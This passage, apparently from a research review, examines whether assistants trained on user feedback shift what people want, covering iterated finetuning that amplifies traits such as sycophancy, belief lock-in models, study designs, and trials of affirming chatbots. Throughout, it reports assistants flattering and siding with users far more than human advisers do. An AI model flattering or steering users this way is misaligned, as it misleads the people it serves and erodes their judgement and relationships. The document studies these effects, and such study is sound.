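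Lengthening the horizon can therefore encourage influence that users come to accept, even though it discourages influence they come to resent. It also makes new kinds of influence possible, since some changes in a person take many steps. OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is a sensible response to flattery that users tire of. But the same policy would favour the quick answers in the example, because the man's standard has fallen and he is satisfied with them in the long term.

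Developers may also count later turns when they choose between versions, even if they don't when they train each one. Han and colleagues' measure of retention, for example, covers a user's second week, after the user has had a week to adjust. Training can also interact with changes in users in ways other than steering.

### Drift without a plan

Suppose a developer compares quick and checked answers to the same questions, and people prefer the quick one 55% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant in the standard way, with a preference model and a penalty of weight $\beta$ on movement away from the starting model. The best solution multiplies the odds of a quick answer by

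$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $p$ is the share of comparisons that quick answers win. If the starting model gives quick answers half the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to $(0.55/0.45)^{10}$, or about 7.4. The trained assistant then gives quick answers 88% of the time, so a slight majority among raters has become a large one in the assistant's behaviour.

Whether this grows over further rounds depends on where each round of training starts and whether users have changed. In the table below, the developer either restarts from the original model each round or continues from the latest one. Users either stay the same or move a tenth of the way from their current rate of preferring quick answers towards the rate at which the assistant gives them. The tenth is an invented figure, and no study cited here has measured it.

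| | Share of quick answers after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart each round, users unchanged | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Restart each round, users drift | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| Continue from latest model, users unchanged | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |
| Continue from latest model, users drift | 88% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

In this model, quick answers keep becoming more common if users' preferences drift, even though each answer receives a single score and training doesn't reward the assistant for changing anyone. This also happens if users don't change and the developer keeps training the latest model on the same slight preference. An assistant becoming more extreme with each version is therefore not evidence that its users have changed.

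Restarting from the original model undoes changes in the model but not in its users, so it prevents the growth only when users' preferences stay the same. In the second row, users prefer quick answers about 62% of the time after two rounds, and they will bring that preference to the next set of comparisons.

Drift also doesn't inherently favour low-effort answers. If people had preferred quick answers only 45% of the time, the first round would have produced an assistant that gave checked answers 88% of the time, and users would have drifted towards those. The loop amplifies whatever people prefer at the start. In most of the comparisons described earlier, longer answers beat shorter ones, so on that evidence drift might make assistants more expensive to run. It would more plausibly favour low-effort answers through features such as tidy layout or a confident tone.

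Users could also come to want less of what an assistant supplies. Some people tire of what they get too often, as users seem to have done with GPT-4o's flattery. If that happens, their feedback will correct the assistant.

Changes in who uses the assistant can also look like drift. Suppose 55 of 100 users prefer quick answers and 45 prefer checked ones, and 20 of the 45 leave in frustration. Now 55 of the remaining 80 users, or 69%, prefer quick answers, although nobody has changed their mind. The next version learns from this majority just as it would if users' preferences had changed. To tell the two apart, a developer would need to follow the same people over time, including those who leave.

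### What repeated training does to a trait

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested the model's side of this loop. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The team gave each model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism ("lucky") and a mystical, effusive tone ("bliss"). They then trained a series of models, each on text the previous one had written, and had GPT-4o-mini score the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model given the trait.

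In one method, each model was trained to imitate the previous model's answers to people's everyday dilemmas. Every cycle restarted from the original model, so a trait could pass to the next model only through the written answers. Traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for 20 cycles without growing. When traits did grow, the growth depended on small details of the setup. For example, the lucky trait grew when the team began with 24 sample answers and used 30 or 40 new ones per cycle, but when they began with 26, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle.

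The team repeated some of these exceptions with different random choices. When they started from the same trait-bearing model, sycophancy grew again in five out of ten attempts, and luckiness in none. When they also retrained the trait-bearing model, neither grew again. A second method used free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate how models learn from web text that earlier models wrote. Traits grew in 12 of 270 runs with this method.

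The third method, direct preference optimisation, is the most relevant to user feedback. It trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate preference model. Each cycle treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, and the next cycle continued training from the latest model. Under these conditions, the lucky and bliss traits grew reliably across many settings, sometimes to an extreme.

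When the team restarted from the original model in each cycle, this growth mostly disappeared. In those runs, it appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and it stopped after the second cycle. This pattern resembles the two rows of the table in which users stay the same.

The growth of a trait often made the models obviously worse. In the imitation experiments, the luckiest model answered almost entirely in emojis. Direct preference optimisation did less damage, and answers stayed fairly coherent, although in some runs the sentences became very short. A developer could therefore mistake a growing trait for good style if it was appealing enough.

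The researchers used no human ratings in these experiments. They assumed that users would always prefer the latest model's answers, partly because people might drift towards the models they use. The study shows what happens if users behave this way, but not whether they do. Roe and colleagues name sycophancy as a trait that user feedback might amplify, but it wasn't among the four traits they trained with direct preference optimisation. They also used small datasets, single-turn prompts and only 12 test questions per trait.

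They advise limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. That should stop a fixed preference from compounding, but it would do less for users who have changed, the situation described in the fourth premise.

### When people and models learn from each other

Research on how AI assistants change their users mostly concerns beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that feedback between people and language models can reinforce beliefs until a population settles on false ones that are hard to change. They support the idea with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations.

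In the mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements. They each tell the assistant their current estimate and how confident they are. The assistant combines the estimates and reports the result, which they use to update their own. The error is that they treat this result as independent evidence, even though it already includes their own earlier estimates. They count their own opinions twice, so they become too confident. They then report that inflated confidence to the assistant, which spreads it to everyone else.

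Let $N$ be the number of people plus the one assistant, $\lambda_1$ the weight the assistant gives each person's report, and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the assistant's. The group becomes confident in a false value if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the left side is 0.81 and everyone eventually finds the true value. Raising both weights to 0.11 makes it 1.21, and everyone settles on a false value. Mild trust is enough to cause this because so many people influence the same assistant. However, people may give a source less weight as the group behind it grows, and outside evidence such as fact-checking counteracts the loop.

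The result doesn't transfer directly to preferences, because they have no true value to converge on, but the double-counting problem still applies. A developer who treats ratings as independent evidence of what people want will overestimate the strength of that evidence if earlier assistants shaped the ratings.

In the simulation, 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and consulted an adviser that was also GPT-4.1-Nano. The adviser saw all their opinions and broadcast a summary, and the copies then updated their opinions. On all four topics, varied opinions converged near one end of the scale. No model received further training, and the same model played both roles, so the convergence may reflect how readily GPT-4.1-Nano agrees with an apparent expert, which is a poor guide to how people would respond.

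An assistant's memory can produce a similar loop for one person. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a user's values by $V$ and his assistant's picture of them by $M$. The picture moves towards the user at a rate $\lambda$, and the assistant draws the user towards the picture with strength $\alpha$. Experience also draws him, with strength $w$, towards the values $E$ that suit his circumstances. Leaving out friends and random exploration, the equations are

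$$M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda(V_t - M_t), \qquad V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t).$$

If circumstances change steadily by $d$ at each step, the user ends up trailing them by

$$E - V = \frac{d}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose $d = 0.01$ and $w = 0.1$. Without the assistant's influence, he trails his circumstances by 0.1. An assistant with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a slow memory, $\lambda = 0.1$, triples the gap to 0.3, because its out-of-date profile keeps him closer to how he used to be. If the memory updates faster, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the gap is only 0.14. In this model, he also uses the assistant more the better it matches him, regardless of whether either suits his circumstances, so he can keep using it heavily while both fall behind.

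This loop would preserve a preference for careful answers as easily as a preference for quick ones. Tomašev and colleagues study it with mathematics and simulation, without data from users, so they leave open how strongly a real assistant influences people's values.

Qiu and colleagues have come closest to observing a whole loop, by analysing real conversations. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with older GPT models through a website over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in people's messages were. Over the year, this variety fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo.

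They also looked at three dates on which the website switched to a newer version of a model. The researchers reasoned that if newer models had learned from people whom earlier models had influenced, each switch should speed up the loss of variety. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three dates. They then compared each person's messages before and after the switches for the most active 1% of users, controlling for other factors. Variety fell on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, which did not include the main measure (p = 0.07).

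Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version might handle some subjects better or refuse others more often, and people would then change what they asked about without wanting anything different. The records also don't show whether earlier users' feedback shaped the new versions. And because someone could ask about fewer subjects and still insist that every answer be checked, a narrower range of concepts in people's messages doesn't mean they are more willing to accept quick answers.

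## How a shift in preference is measured

Suppose a woman has used a feedback-trained assistant every day for a year and now accepts quick answers she would once have rejected. To find out why her preferences changed, a researcher would need to know what she would want today if she had spent the year with an assistant trained differently, or with no assistant.

Let $Y_F$ be how often she would choose a quick answer over a checked one after a year with the feedback-trained assistant, $Y_O$ how often after a year with the other assistant, and $Y_N$ how often after a year with none. Then

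$$Y_F - Y_N = (Y_F - Y_O) + (Y_O - Y_N).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the training, and the second is the effect of having any assistant at all. If the three figures were 50%, 45% and 30%, the assistant would have moved her by 20 points, but only 5 of those would come from the training.

Researchers can't observe the same person over the same year under different conditions, so they compare averages across groups of people. An average can hide changes in individuals. If half the users become 10 points keener on quick answers and the other half become 10 points less keen, the average stays the same.

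### Surveys, assignment and choice

The simplest method is to ask people the same questions before and after a period of use. Their answers may also change for other reasons, such as a new job or general improvements in AI products. The wording also has to stay the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) report a three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They first asked people how inclined they were to seek advice from "an AI chatbot", and later asked about the particular chatbot those people had been using. A difference between the two answers might only mean that people thought better of this chatbot than of chatbots in general. The researchers therefore left the first answer out of their main analysis, though including it led to the same conclusion.

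Random assignment controls for outside events because they affect every group alike. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or none. The group without a chatbot had no task between surveys, so any difference between it and the other groups could come from the twelve sessions those groups spent describing a personal problem. That can't explain a difference between the affirming and neutral groups, because both did the sessions.

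*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial in which participants were also randomly assigned a topic of conversation and a model that either could or could not remember earlier sessions. People who choose to discuss their troubles with a chatbot probably differ from people who choose to discuss politics, and assigning the topic removes that difference. Assigning memory separates the effect of the model's manner from the effect of what it has stored about the user.

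Neither trial varied training on user feedback. Ibrahim and colleagues set the chatbot's style mainly with written instructions, and Kirk and colleagues set it by adjusting the model's internal activity. Both methods control a trait well, but the trait's effects are evidence about feedback-based training only if such training produces the trait at a similar strength. Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta did vary such training but didn't measure what users wanted afterwards.

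Outside trials, people pick their own assistants. A researcher can allow for this by asking participants which assistant they would choose, then deciding at random whether they get it. Suppose 400 people choose a careful assistant, and 200 of them are randomly given a quick one instead. At the end, 30% of those 200 choose the quick assistant, compared with 10% of those who got the careful one. This would show that using the quick assistant can change the preferences of people who initially chose against it, not only those who were undecided. But people who don't get their choice may quit. They may also come to think less of the assistant they couldn't have, as in Elster's account of sour grapes, so the researcher should ask again after both assistants have been available for a while.

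Blind choice removes the influence of brands and labels. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 500 people short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots in random order and asked which one they would most want to continue with. This measures a preference at one moment, so a researcher would have to run the test before and after a period of use to detect a change. After weeks with one assistant, people may recognise its style without a label, so it's better to test them on unfamiliar assistants that share the trait being studied. Very short conversations also favour assistants that people like at first.

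### Prices, waiting times and logs

A choice shows which option a person ranks higher but not by how much. Someone who would once have paid $8 extra for a checked answer but would now pay only $1 extra still picks it when the prices are equal, so the choice doesn't show that the preference has weakened.

Economists measure such amounts with a price list. On each row, the participant chooses between a service and a sum of money, and the sum falls from row to row. The row where she switches to the service shows roughly what it is worth to her. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, working paper 2021, final version 2022) used such a list to value a tool that let people limit their own phone use. A computer had picked a few participants to receive what they chose on one random row, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 for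 three weeks with the tool.

A researcher could use the same method to find how many seconds a user would wait for a checked answer. Both money and time can be misleading measures. For example, a person whose rent has gone up may pay less for everything, which a researcher could detect by also asking her to price something unrelated, such as a music subscription. Kirk and colleagues measured willingness to give up time more simply, by letting participants stay a little longer at the end of the study to say goodbye to the chatbot. Staying is harder to fake than a tick on a form, although some people may do it out of politeness.

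Usage logs don't depend on users' memory or honesty. Allcott and colleagues' software recorded every five seconds which app was on a participant's screen, but not what she was looking at or what she did on her other devices. An assistant's logs would have similar gaps. They could show that a user had stopped asking for sources, but not whether she had lost interest, learned to find them herself or started using a rival product for those questions.

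Researchers can test how much of a change depends on continued use by having some users stop using the assistant for a while, then measuring their preferences again. Other users have to carry on as before for comparison. The break itself can change people, for instance by giving them practice at reading long reports again.

### A trial with invented numbers

Suppose 2,000 people take part in a trial. Half get a feedback-trained assistant, and half get one that started as the same model but had no training on user feedback. Before the trial and after three months of use, each person tries two unfamiliar, unlabelled assistants, one quick and one that checks its answers, and picks one. The share picking the quick assistant rises from 30% to 42% in the first group and from 30% to 33% in the second. The effect of the training is

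$$(42 - 30) - (33 - 30) = 9 \text{ points}.$$

A before-and-after survey of the first group alone would have shown a shift of 12 points, including 3 that would have happened anyway. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval for the remaining 9 points runs from about 5 to 13. With 100 in each, it would run from about −4 to 22, so the trial couldn't show that there was an effect.

Those intervals assume that everyone finishes. Suppose the training changes nobody's preference, so that 33% would pick the quick assistant in both groups. In the first group, 214 people who prefer checked answers leave because the assistant frustrates them. Of the 786 who remain, 330 pick the quick assistant, which is 42%. If 214 people leave the second group for reasons unrelated to their preference, its share stays at 33%. The researcher sees a 9-point difference and identical drop-out rates, although the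 training had no effect.

The first round of choices would give this away. About 38% of the people who stayed in the first group had picked the quick assistant at the start, so their own share rose by only about 4 points. That check fails if the people who left would have changed their minds differently from those who stayed. The worst case is that everyone who left the first group would have picked the careful assistant and everyone who left the second would have picked the quick one. If a share $d$ of each group leaves, the true effect is then

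$$0.09(1-d) - d.$$

If 5% leave, at least 3.5 of the 9 points remain, but if 10% leave, the true effect could be slightly negative. Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of participants with a chatbot and 10% of those without one. The worst case is very unlikely, but losses this large can matter when an effect is small. Allcott and colleagues lost only 5.6% after telling people which group they were in. Just before that, they had asked participants to either drop out immediately or commit to finishing, and they held back most of the payment until the end.

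Even with nobody missing, the 9 points could reflect something people learned, the assistant they used most recently, or a lasting change. Two additions to the trial help to separate these explanations. First, the researcher asks people how many of 100 quick answers they think are right, tells everyone the true figure and lets them choose again. The researcher then takes the assistants away from both groups and has them make the choice once more eight weeks later.

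| When people choose | Feedback-trained group | Other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Last day of use | 42% | 33% | 9 |
| Same day, once everyone knows how often quick answers are right | 38% | 32% | 6 |
| Eight weeks later | 35% | 31% | 4 |

On these figures, 3 points came from beliefs about accuracy and 2 faded once people had spent some time away. The remaining 4 are the best candidate for a preference shift. The follow-up wouldn't have been enough without the belief question, because a false belief can last eight weeks as easily as a preference can. The researcher also has to ask about beliefs again at the end, in case people forgot the true figure or never accepted it. Some of the 4 points could still reflect lost skill, if people in the first group had become slower at reading checked answers.

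### What happened when the payments stopped

A study by Allcott and colleagues shows how to detect a habit. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one three-week period. Participants knew three weeks in advance whether they would get the offer.

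| Three-week period | Daily use in the paid group, compared with the unpaid group |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before payment | 5 minutes less |
| During payment | 56 minutes less |
| First period after payment | 19 minutes less |
| Second period after payment | 12 minutes less |

If the money had been the only thing keeping people off these apps, the difference would have disappeared when the money did. The 19 and 12 minutes are evidence that using the apps less made people use them less later. Allcott and colleagues describe this with a habit stock $s$, which past use builds up:

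$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is use in period $t$, and $\rho$ is the share that carries over to the next period. The figures in the table give a rough value for $\rho$. When payment stopped, the effect fell to 19/56, or 0.34, of its earlier size, and then to 12/19, or 0.63, of what was left. If use rises in proportion to the habit stock and people don't plan ahead, $\rho$ is the difference between the two ratios, or about 0.3. On the same assumptions, the effect would keep shrinking to 0.63 of its size each period and be under two minutes a day about four months after the last payment. So three weeks of payment changed later behaviour, but the change was already wearing off, and whether it counts as lasting depends on the cutoff.

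The experiment also doesn't show what the habit consisted of. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, that habit formation can reflect learning or investment. A woman who is paid to stay off Facebook may discover that she doesn't miss it, or she may take up running. Asking her before and after the paid weeks how much she expects to enjoy an hour on Facebook would help distinguish the two.

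People knew they were forming habits, since they correctly predicted that they would still be using the apps less after the payments ended. Yet they barely cut down in the weeks before payment, though this would have made the paid weeks easier. A user may therefore ask for quick answers even when she knows they will make her impatient with slow ones.

Logs can also mislead when people use something more than they want to. Allcott and colleagues gave a separate random group a tool for setting daily limits, and its members used the apps 22 minutes less a day over 12 weeks without being paid to. Similarly, a user might accept every quick answer her assistant offers but also pay for a setting that forces it to check its answers. A trial that recorded only her clicks would miss her preference for checked answers.

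The participants were volunteers using phone apps early in the pandemic, so the numbers don't apply to AI assistants, but the method does. A researcher could pay a random half of each group in the invented trial to stop using their assistant for three weeks. If later use fell equally in both groups, assistants would be habit-forming, but training on user feedback wouldn't have made them more habit-forming.

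### Questions that alter or miss the answer

Asking people what they want might change what they want, particularly if the questions come from a language model. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) checked for this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. Some participants spent five minutes answering GPT-4's questions about which articles they like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Others wrote down their preferences unaided. Everyone then judged a set of test cases, and the share answering "yes" to each was about the same in both groups. Li and colleagues concluded that the questions had not shifted people's judgements.

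This result is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants to use a chatbot as an interviewer. The groups were small, with 20 to 30 people for each method and subject, so a difference of 15 points on a single case could easily have gone unnoticed. A shift in the same direction across many cases would have been easier to detect. The check compared different people after one short session, so it would also have missed changes that cancelled out. GPT-4 asked questions and didn't supply answers or praise, so the result is little evidence of what months of ordinary use would do.

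A participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu a few minutes later. This person most likely hadn't thought of universities. If a trial asked for general principles at the start and judgements about cases at the end, researchers could mistake such an oversight for a change in preference.

Ready-made questionnaires can also miss dependence that people report when asked directly. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. All the respondents also answered questions from existing scales of AI dependence, and even those 74 averaged on the "disagree" side.

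People who felt more dependent tended to score higher on many of the scales' questions, but scores were generally low. When asked whether they could not bear to lose access to chatbots, the typical answer in both groups was the strongest possible disagreement. When the young adults spoke of dependence, they mostly meant milder things, such as turning to a chatbot first, saving effort and handing over decisions. How often they used a chatbot distinguished the two groups much better than how long each session lasted. If nearly everyone in a trial starts at the bottom of a scale, the scale could miss a moderate rise in reliance and couldn't show a fall.

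People's own reports don't directly measure what they want either. One participant felt somewhat dependent on the chatbot but used it for material that seemed to have no future use, "to just get it over with". Such a student might depend on a chatbot for every assignment and still prefer a good teacher for anything worth learning.

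## Whether people come to prefer an agreeable assistant to other people

The strongest evidence on whether assistants change what people want comes from conversations about personal troubles. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister can ask a friend for advice, or ask a chatbot that will probably take her side. Researchers have compared advice from people and chatbots, assigned users to more and less agreeable chatbots, and asked those users afterwards whom they would rather talk to.

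### How often assistants take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared how 11 AI models and human advisers replied to 3,027 requests for personal advice. They counted how often a reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The models gave such approval 49% more often than the humans did.

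The 49% figure is easy to misread as a relative increase. Humans approved 39% of the time, so a relative increase of 49% would put the models at about 58%. But the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), lists rates between 77% and 94% for the models, with an average of about 87%. On these questions, the models' average is therefore about 48 percentage points above the human rate, and more than twice as high. The Decoder's news report *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the result as "49 percent more often" in its text and in percentage points under its chart.

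Most replies neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, and these rates leave them out. When all replies are counted, the humans approved in 12% of them, GPT-4o in 19% and GPT-5 in 39%, while two of the smaller models approved about as often as the humans. The humans told the user she was wrong in 19% of replies, and GPT-4o did so in under 2%.

The human advisers were professional columnists and people who wrote popular replies on Reddit. They don't know the person asking and lose nothing by being blunt. A friend may be gentler, so the gap between an assistant and the people a user would actually ask could be smaller than the measured one. In a second comparison, the models sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 forum disputes, against 0% for humans. The human figure is zero because the team picked only disputes in which the forum had blamed the user. The team ran these tests between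 March and August 2025, so the rates apply only to assistants of that time.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where forum readers had blamed them, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

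In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Those with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison. They instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user told it. Some of the difference may therefore come from disapproval making people contrite rather than approval making them stubborn. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one. One conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other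 person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two experiments measured different outcomes, so both results can be right, but they suggest that disapproval caused a good part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

The missing neutral condition also affects the finding about return visits. Few people would want a second conversation with a chatbot that had condemned them throughout the first, so a difference of about 0.6 points in willingness to return is modest.

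In another of the experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written all of them. Participants were about 0.7 points more willing to return to an adviser they believed was human. Approval had a larger effect, raising willingness to return by about one point, so an approving AI might still attract people more than a disapproving friend.

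These studies show that people are drawn to agreeable assistants. They don't show whether using one changes what people want, because each participant answered only once, after a single reply or conversation, and many people probably enjoyed being told they were right long before they used a chatbot. Researchers have to follow people for longer to find such a change.

### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

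Ibrahim and colleagues did this in the longest of five studies, which had 3,075 participants in total. The shorter studies help explain its results. People seeking advice said they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical information equally from both. When other participants discussed a problem with a chatbot, they found the affirming version more understanding and reassuring than the neutral one, but no more informative. The affirming version's advantage was therefore in the kinds of support people mainly seek from friends and family.

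In a third study, 592 people talked through a problem with one of the two chatbots and then imagined raising the same problem with a friend, partner or relative of their choice. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

The main trial assigned 1,364 people to use an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot, for three weeks. The table compares the affirming and neutral groups.

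| Measure | Affirming chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as advisers | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| How much more people felt understood by others than by the chatbot | 0.13 points against 0.56 |

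The first difference corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.19, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one with the affirming chatbot would lean further towards the chatbot about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. On average, people in the affirming group still leaned slightly towards friends and family.

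The shift towards the chatbot also appeared early and persisted through the three weeks. If each conversation had changed people's wants a little more, the difference should have grown. An early, steady difference fits a simpler explanation, that people soon found the affirming chatbot pleasant to confide in and their answers reflected only a better opinion of that chatbot.

The drop in social satisfaction is more surprising, because these people saw others as often as the neutral group did and felt that others understood them about as well. Ibrahim and colleagues think comparison with the chatbot caused the drop. In their analysis, the narrower gap between feeling understood by the chatbot and by people accounted for 41% of the effect. That would resemble the case of the American soldiers, whose frustration depended on what they had been led to expect. A user might rate an evening with friends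 lower than before and still prefer it to an evening with the chatbot. But the analysis can't show which came first, because people who are dissatisfied with their friends may also warm to a chatbot.

The difference of 0.19 points could mean that the affirming chatbot lowered social satisfaction or that the neutral one raised it. We can't use the group without a chatbot to tell which, because it took only the first and last surveys, and the researchers asked about advisers and social satisfaction in the weekly ones. That group did answer questions about feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and self-regard, but the affirming and neutral groups did not differ significantly on any of these.

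The trial probably overstates the effect of an ordinary mix of conversations. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because affirming and neutral chatbots differ most on those topics. Ordinary conversations also include requests, such as for a recipe, on which the two would differ much less.

### A choice between unlabelled chatbots

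Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the three styles of chatbot without labels. Of these, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

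Participants formed this preference within three exchanges, so three weeks of affirmation can't have created it. The result more directly supports the claim that people reward agreement than the claim that assistants change what people want. Earlier assistants could have shaped some participants' tastes, but the experiment can't detect that because it didn't measure their preferences before they used AI. More than two in five participants chose one of the less agreeable chatbots, so a developer who gave everyone the majority's favourite would ignore the preferences of a large minority.

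### Five minutes with an AI or a stranger

An assistant can appeal to people because it agrees with them, or because it listens at length and doesn't seem to judge. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied the overall effect of talking to an AI. In two experiments, participants described a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference.

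Afterwards, participants said whom they would choose next time. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Participants' first choices suggest that something other than being won over by five minutes with an AI explains the difference.

| Conversation partner | Chose AI beforehand | Chose AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI (529 people) | 67.7% | 70.1% |
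| Stranger (415 people) | 62.2% | 45.5% |

The AI group barely changed, while the stranger group moved 17 points towards people. So most of the gap arose because talking to a stranger made people more willing to talk to strangers. The wording changed slightly, from "another participant" in the first question to "a human stranger" in the second. The second sounds less inviting, which makes the move towards strangers more impressive.

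The assignment was not perfectly random either, because the software moved participants to the AI group if it couldn't find them a human partner within three minutes. This may partly explain why the two groups started at different levels. The human partners were also fairly easy to outdo. They were fellow participants who had been told to be supportive, and they wrote about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote 57.

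Participants rated the AI conversation above the human one mainly if they had wanted to talk to an AI. Those who had wanted a person but got an AI enjoyed the conversation no more than people who talked to a stranger. However, they were more likely to choose an AI next time than participants who had wanted a person and got one.

### A month of personal conversations

A choice made seconds after a conversation may not last, so Shi and colleagues also report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, they said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues", and they could pick both a chatbot and a person.

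| Daily topic | Chose AI: before and after | Chose a person: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |

The share of people choosing AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 points in the non-personal group. After the month, many more people in the personal group still chose a person than chose an AI.

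These are survey answers, and nobody recorded whom the participants actually confided in. The analysis also includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, or 39%. The researchers excluded many of the others for missing daily tasks, using the chatbot too little or skipping surveys.

The losses may have distorted the comparison between groups. Random assignment should give groups similar starting points, but 31.6% of the personal group chose AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance would produce a gap that wide less than 1% of the time. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their private lives may have dropped out of the personal group, or skipped its tasks, more often than others. Shi and colleagues adjust for each person's first answer, which removes the difference in starting points, but the people who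 stayed may also have been more likely to warm to the chatbot, and the adjustment can't rule that out.

### Learning, or wanting something different

A change only counts as a shift in preference if it goes beyond what new knowledge would explain, and these participants learned a good deal about the AI. After five minutes with it, they rated it about 1.1 points higher out of 7 for emotional support than they had expected to, and half a point higher for not judging them. Those who had originally wanted a person came to rate the AI's emotional support as highly as those who favored the AI had at the start.

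Participants who met a stranger also changed their beliefs, rating strangers 1.2 points higher for not judging them than they had beforehand. Expected judgement was one of the two beliefs that best predicted people's first choice, so it makes sense that they became more willing to choose a person after finding strangers less judgemental than they had expected. They may have wanted a sympathetic, unjudging listener all along and changed only their beliefs about who would be one.

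Two details of the month-long trial also support the learning explanation. First, the non-personal group used ChatGPT every day too, so if regular use created a general pull towards the assistant, that group should have felt it. Its members had little opportunity to learn how the assistant handles personal troubles. Second, only about 10% of conversations in the group free to discuss anything concerned emotional support, compared with 43% in the personal group, yet the choice of AI rose almost as much (9.5 points against 11.6). A person can learn that an assistant is a decent listener from one or two good conversations, whereas a pull that grew with each comforting conversation should have been much stronger in the personal group.

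In another analysis, however, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, even after Shi and colleagues adjusted for their first choice and assigned topic. But people who confide more give the chatbot more feelings to validate, and they may already have been growing fonder of it.

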